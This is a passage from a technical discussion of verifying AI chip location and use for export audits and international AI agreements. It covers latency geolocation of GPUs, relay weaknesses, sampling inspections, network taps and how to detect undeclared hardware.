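Here ρ is the time between sending a request and receiving the reply, c is the speed of light in a vacuum, and κ is about two-thirds, because light travels more slowly in glass fibre. Each millisecond of delay adds about 100 km to the maximum distance. If an inspector's server in Singapore receives a reply after 5 milliseconds, the machine that sent it is at most 500 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

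An inspector can learn much less from a reply that takes 50 milliseconds. The machine may be in Shanghai, or it may be in Singapore, with the delay caused by a congested network or added on purpose by the operator. A short delay can confirm the declared location, but a long one doesn't prove that the chip has moved. In practice, inspectors should require a prompt reply and send someone to the site if none arrives.

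Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented GPUs. To locate a B200, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published positions. They discarded one probe because its result was physically impossible for its registered location. The nearest remaining probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of that probe. Together, the 168 probes placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

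Results were worse with fewer probes nearby. The method could only place a V100 to within 270 km of its declared site. In another test, with 30 reference points, the tightest limit on distance was 3,168 km, and the method could not distinguish the claimed site in Sofia from a decoy in Reykjavik. Each declared site therefore needs a trusted server nearby. Even then, the method identifies a region rather than a building, so it can't show that a GPU is in its declared hall.

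The 79 km limit also depends on the signal travelling through fibre. A radio link carries signals at almost the full speed of light, which would extend the limit to about 118 km. An inspector who suspects a well-funded operator should use the larger figure.

A harder problem is making sure the GPU itself sends the timed reply. In the B200 test, the probes timed an open network port on the host. A small computer near the probes could have answered them while the GPU was in another country. Alpay and Alpay argue that the GPU's timing fingerprint prevents this, because the nearby computer can't reproduce it. But a full measurement of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, so the nearby computer could apparently answer the probes itself and forward the slower fingerprint request to the distant GPU.

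An ordinary attestation report has the same weakness. The complete attestation measured earlier took 1.16 seconds, long enough for light in fibre to travel 116,000 km and back, and 116,000 km is nearly three times the Earth's circumference. Subtracting the usual processing time would help only if that time hardly varied, since an uncertainty of 20 milliseconds adds an uncertainty of 2,000 km to the distance.

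A better design would separate the slow step from the timed one. The GPU would first attest and agree on a fresh secret with the inspector, then use the secret to answer a short challenge within a few milliseconds. Relaying the challenge to a distant GPU would lengthen the delay. The method would fail if someone extracted the secret or the GPU's key and used it on a computer nearby.

According to TRT World, NVIDIA's own location feature relies on the GPU's confidential-computing functions and measures delays to servers that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA has not explained which component answers the timed request, so outsiders can't yet judge whether a relay would defeat the feature. Eastland notes that an industry group including NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

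### Back doors and the manufacturer's key

TRT World reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the US access to secure systems. NVIDIA denies it, saying in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that secret ones would create dangerous vulnerabilities.

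In the US, critics such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy have a related concern that attackers who found a flaw in a location mechanism might learn where governments and armed forces keep their chips, or even disable the chips. Huizenga's text partly addresses this. It directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when considering stronger mechanisms, and it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any hardware changes.

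A chip can sign a reply to a nonce without having a kill switch, so location checks don't require one. NVIDIA denies that its chips have kill switches, but a foreign buyer can't confirm this because the GPU's firmware is closed.

The same distrust would affect treaty inspections. Every NVIDIA certificate chain ends at an American company's root key. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might reasonably worry that the US government could obtain valid certificates for fake GPUs, and American inspectors would have the same worry about accelerators made in China. Both sides may therefore prefer evidence that doesn't depend on either country's manufacturers.

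### Checking a random sample

An inspector on site can check a random sample of the 32,768 GPUs in the example cluster instead of all of them. If 1% of the GPUs are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. At five minutes each, the 300 checks would take 25 hours of work. The number of checks needed rises quickly for rarer problems.

| Wrong GPUs in the example cluster | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
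|---|---|
| 3,277 (10%) | About 29 |
| 328 (1%) | About 300 |
| 33 (0.1%) | About 2,840 |
| 1 | About 31,130 |

Sampling therefore works well for finding large-scale substitution but is poor at finding one stolen GPU. This may be enough for an export audit, since a handful of missing GPUs is too few to train a large model.

The 95% figure depends on several conditions, and the inspector has to control all of them.

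The inspector must choose the devices individually. If someone replaced whole servers, the wrong GPUs are all in about 41 of the 4,096 servers. Checking all eight GPUs in each of 38 servers would give 304 checks with much less walking, but the sample would have only a 32% chance of including one of the replaced servers.

The operator must hand over the list of devices before it learns which ones the inspector will check, and must not be able to move hardware afterwards. With a day's notice, it could borrow genuine GPUs from another site and put them in the selected slots. To prevent this, the inspector can choose the devices at random on arrival and go straight to them.

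A sample of 300 contains three wrong GPUs on average, and three or fewer in about 65% of inspections. An operator that may declare any three GPUs "away for repair" could therefore explain away every wrong device in most inspections. Since real clusters always have servers in repair, the inspector should count each missing GPU as unresolved until someone produces it and its key matches the list.

Finally, for each check to work, the inspector needs its own verifier and nonces, the manufacturer's list of keys, and a way to stop the server from relaying the request, such as disconnecting the server from every network except the verifier's. If a check catches a wrong device only half the time, the chance that 300 checks will catch at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

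### Verifying an agreement between countries

An export audit checks where chips are. A treaty on AI development might also restrict how countries use them, for example by limiting the size of training runs or requiring safety tests for runs above a certain size. Proposals for verifying such treaties combine several methods, not all of which need attestation.

| Method | How it works | Does it need attestation? |
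|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Lists the owner and location of every covered chip | No, but signed reports are harder to fake than labels |
| Chain of custody | Records each transfer of a chip from the factory to its disposal | No, but a key can confirm that the same chip arrived |
| Registry of training transcripts | Stores hashes of the checkpoints, data and code from each declared run, so that inspectors can have parts of it repeated | Not for repeating the work, but repetition doesn't identify the original chips |
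| Network taps | Inspectors' devices measure or copy traffic between servers | Not from the GPUs, though both sides have to trust the tap |
| Sealed servers | Seals, cameras and restricted connections keep hardware in a known state | No |

The first and third methods are most useful together. The example run uses 32,768 GPUs for 90 days, or about 70.8 million GPU-hours. If the registry shows that the operator has enough GPUs to supply 100 million GPU-hours in that time, its other declared jobs should account for the remaining 29.2 million, apart from idle time and repairs. An inspector can't examine a forbidden run if nobody registered its transcript, but can notice that many GPU-hours are unexplained.

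Inspectors could use network taps to check whether GPUs are training together. In the example job, all ranks exchange their changes about every 20 seconds, which should produce regular bursts of traffic across the cluster. Encryption would hide the contents of this traffic but not its timing or volume, unless the operator sent extra traffic to disguise them. If each server had eight network connections, monitoring them all would require 32,768 taps, so inspectors would probably monitor only the links between large groups of servers. A developer could respond by using a slower training method that needs less communication.

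Frequent repairs make it hard to keep individual servers sealed, so inspectors could instead seal the hall, live near the site and check everything that enters or leaves.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. This matters for attestation because nobody has demonstrated signed evidence of what a large, multi-server training run computed. Inspectors can already do physical checks, such as watching a door, but they are slower and more intrusive than signed reports. A country that accepts a few signed reports each week may refuse a permanent foreign team in its most valuable data centre.

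Using several methods also limits the damage if one fails. An operator that extracted a GPU's key could defeat the identity check, but a tap would still record that GPU's traffic.

### The operator's secrets

An honest operator has good reasons to resist some of these checks. The records could reveal the size of its cluster, the timing of its runs and its customers. Repeating part of a run requires the model's parameters and some of its training data, which may be the company's most valuable secrets. Inspectors' equipment could also give an intruder a way into the network.

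Signed device reports are among the least revealing evidence. A set of 300 reports with their certificates takes up 6 MB, assuming 20 KB each. The inspector can bring the nonces on one memory card and take the reports away on another, with no connection to the outside. Both sides can first check that the files contain nothing else. For the inventory and run record, the hashes described earlier let the operator reveal only the entries the inspector selects.

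Repeated training is more difficult because someone has to run the model. One option is to run it on a computer that stays in the operator's building. Both sides would inspect the computer before use, and it would report only whether the results match. The operator would want to be sure that it can't leak the model, and the inspector would want to be sure that it can't report a false match. Attestation could help with both, but only if the two sides trust the manufacturer's root key. If they don't, they could each choose half of a larger set of machines at random, keep some to examine and use the rest.

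### Hardware that nobody declared

The inspector samples from a list of declared GPUs, so no sample, however large, can include an undeclared one. Every declared GPU can have the right key, firmware and location while an undeclared cluster trains a second model in another building.

The best starting point is the manufacturer's sales record. If it shows that the operator bought 40,000 GPUs, and the operator declares the example cluster and its spares, 33,280 in all, then 6,720 are unaccounted for. Over 90 days, those GPUs could provide 14.5 million GPU-hours, about a fifth of the declared run's total. The operator may have sold or scrapped them, but should be able to show where they went.

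Sales records become less useful as chips change hands. Huang told the Senate committee that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted accelerators have reached Chinese buyers through third parties. A registry can track resales only if every seller has to report them. It would also miss chips sold before it began and those from manufacturers in countries that have not joined the agreement.

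Inspectors can look for the building instead. At an assumed 10 kilowatts per server, the example cluster uses about 41 megawatts before cooling, which should be visible in electricity records and probably in the size of the cooling equipment. The 6,720 missing GPUs would need only about 8 megawatts, and an operator could divide them among several ordinary data centres. Finding these GPUs might depend on an employee willing to report them, so an agreement would also need to give employees a safe way to contact the inspectors.
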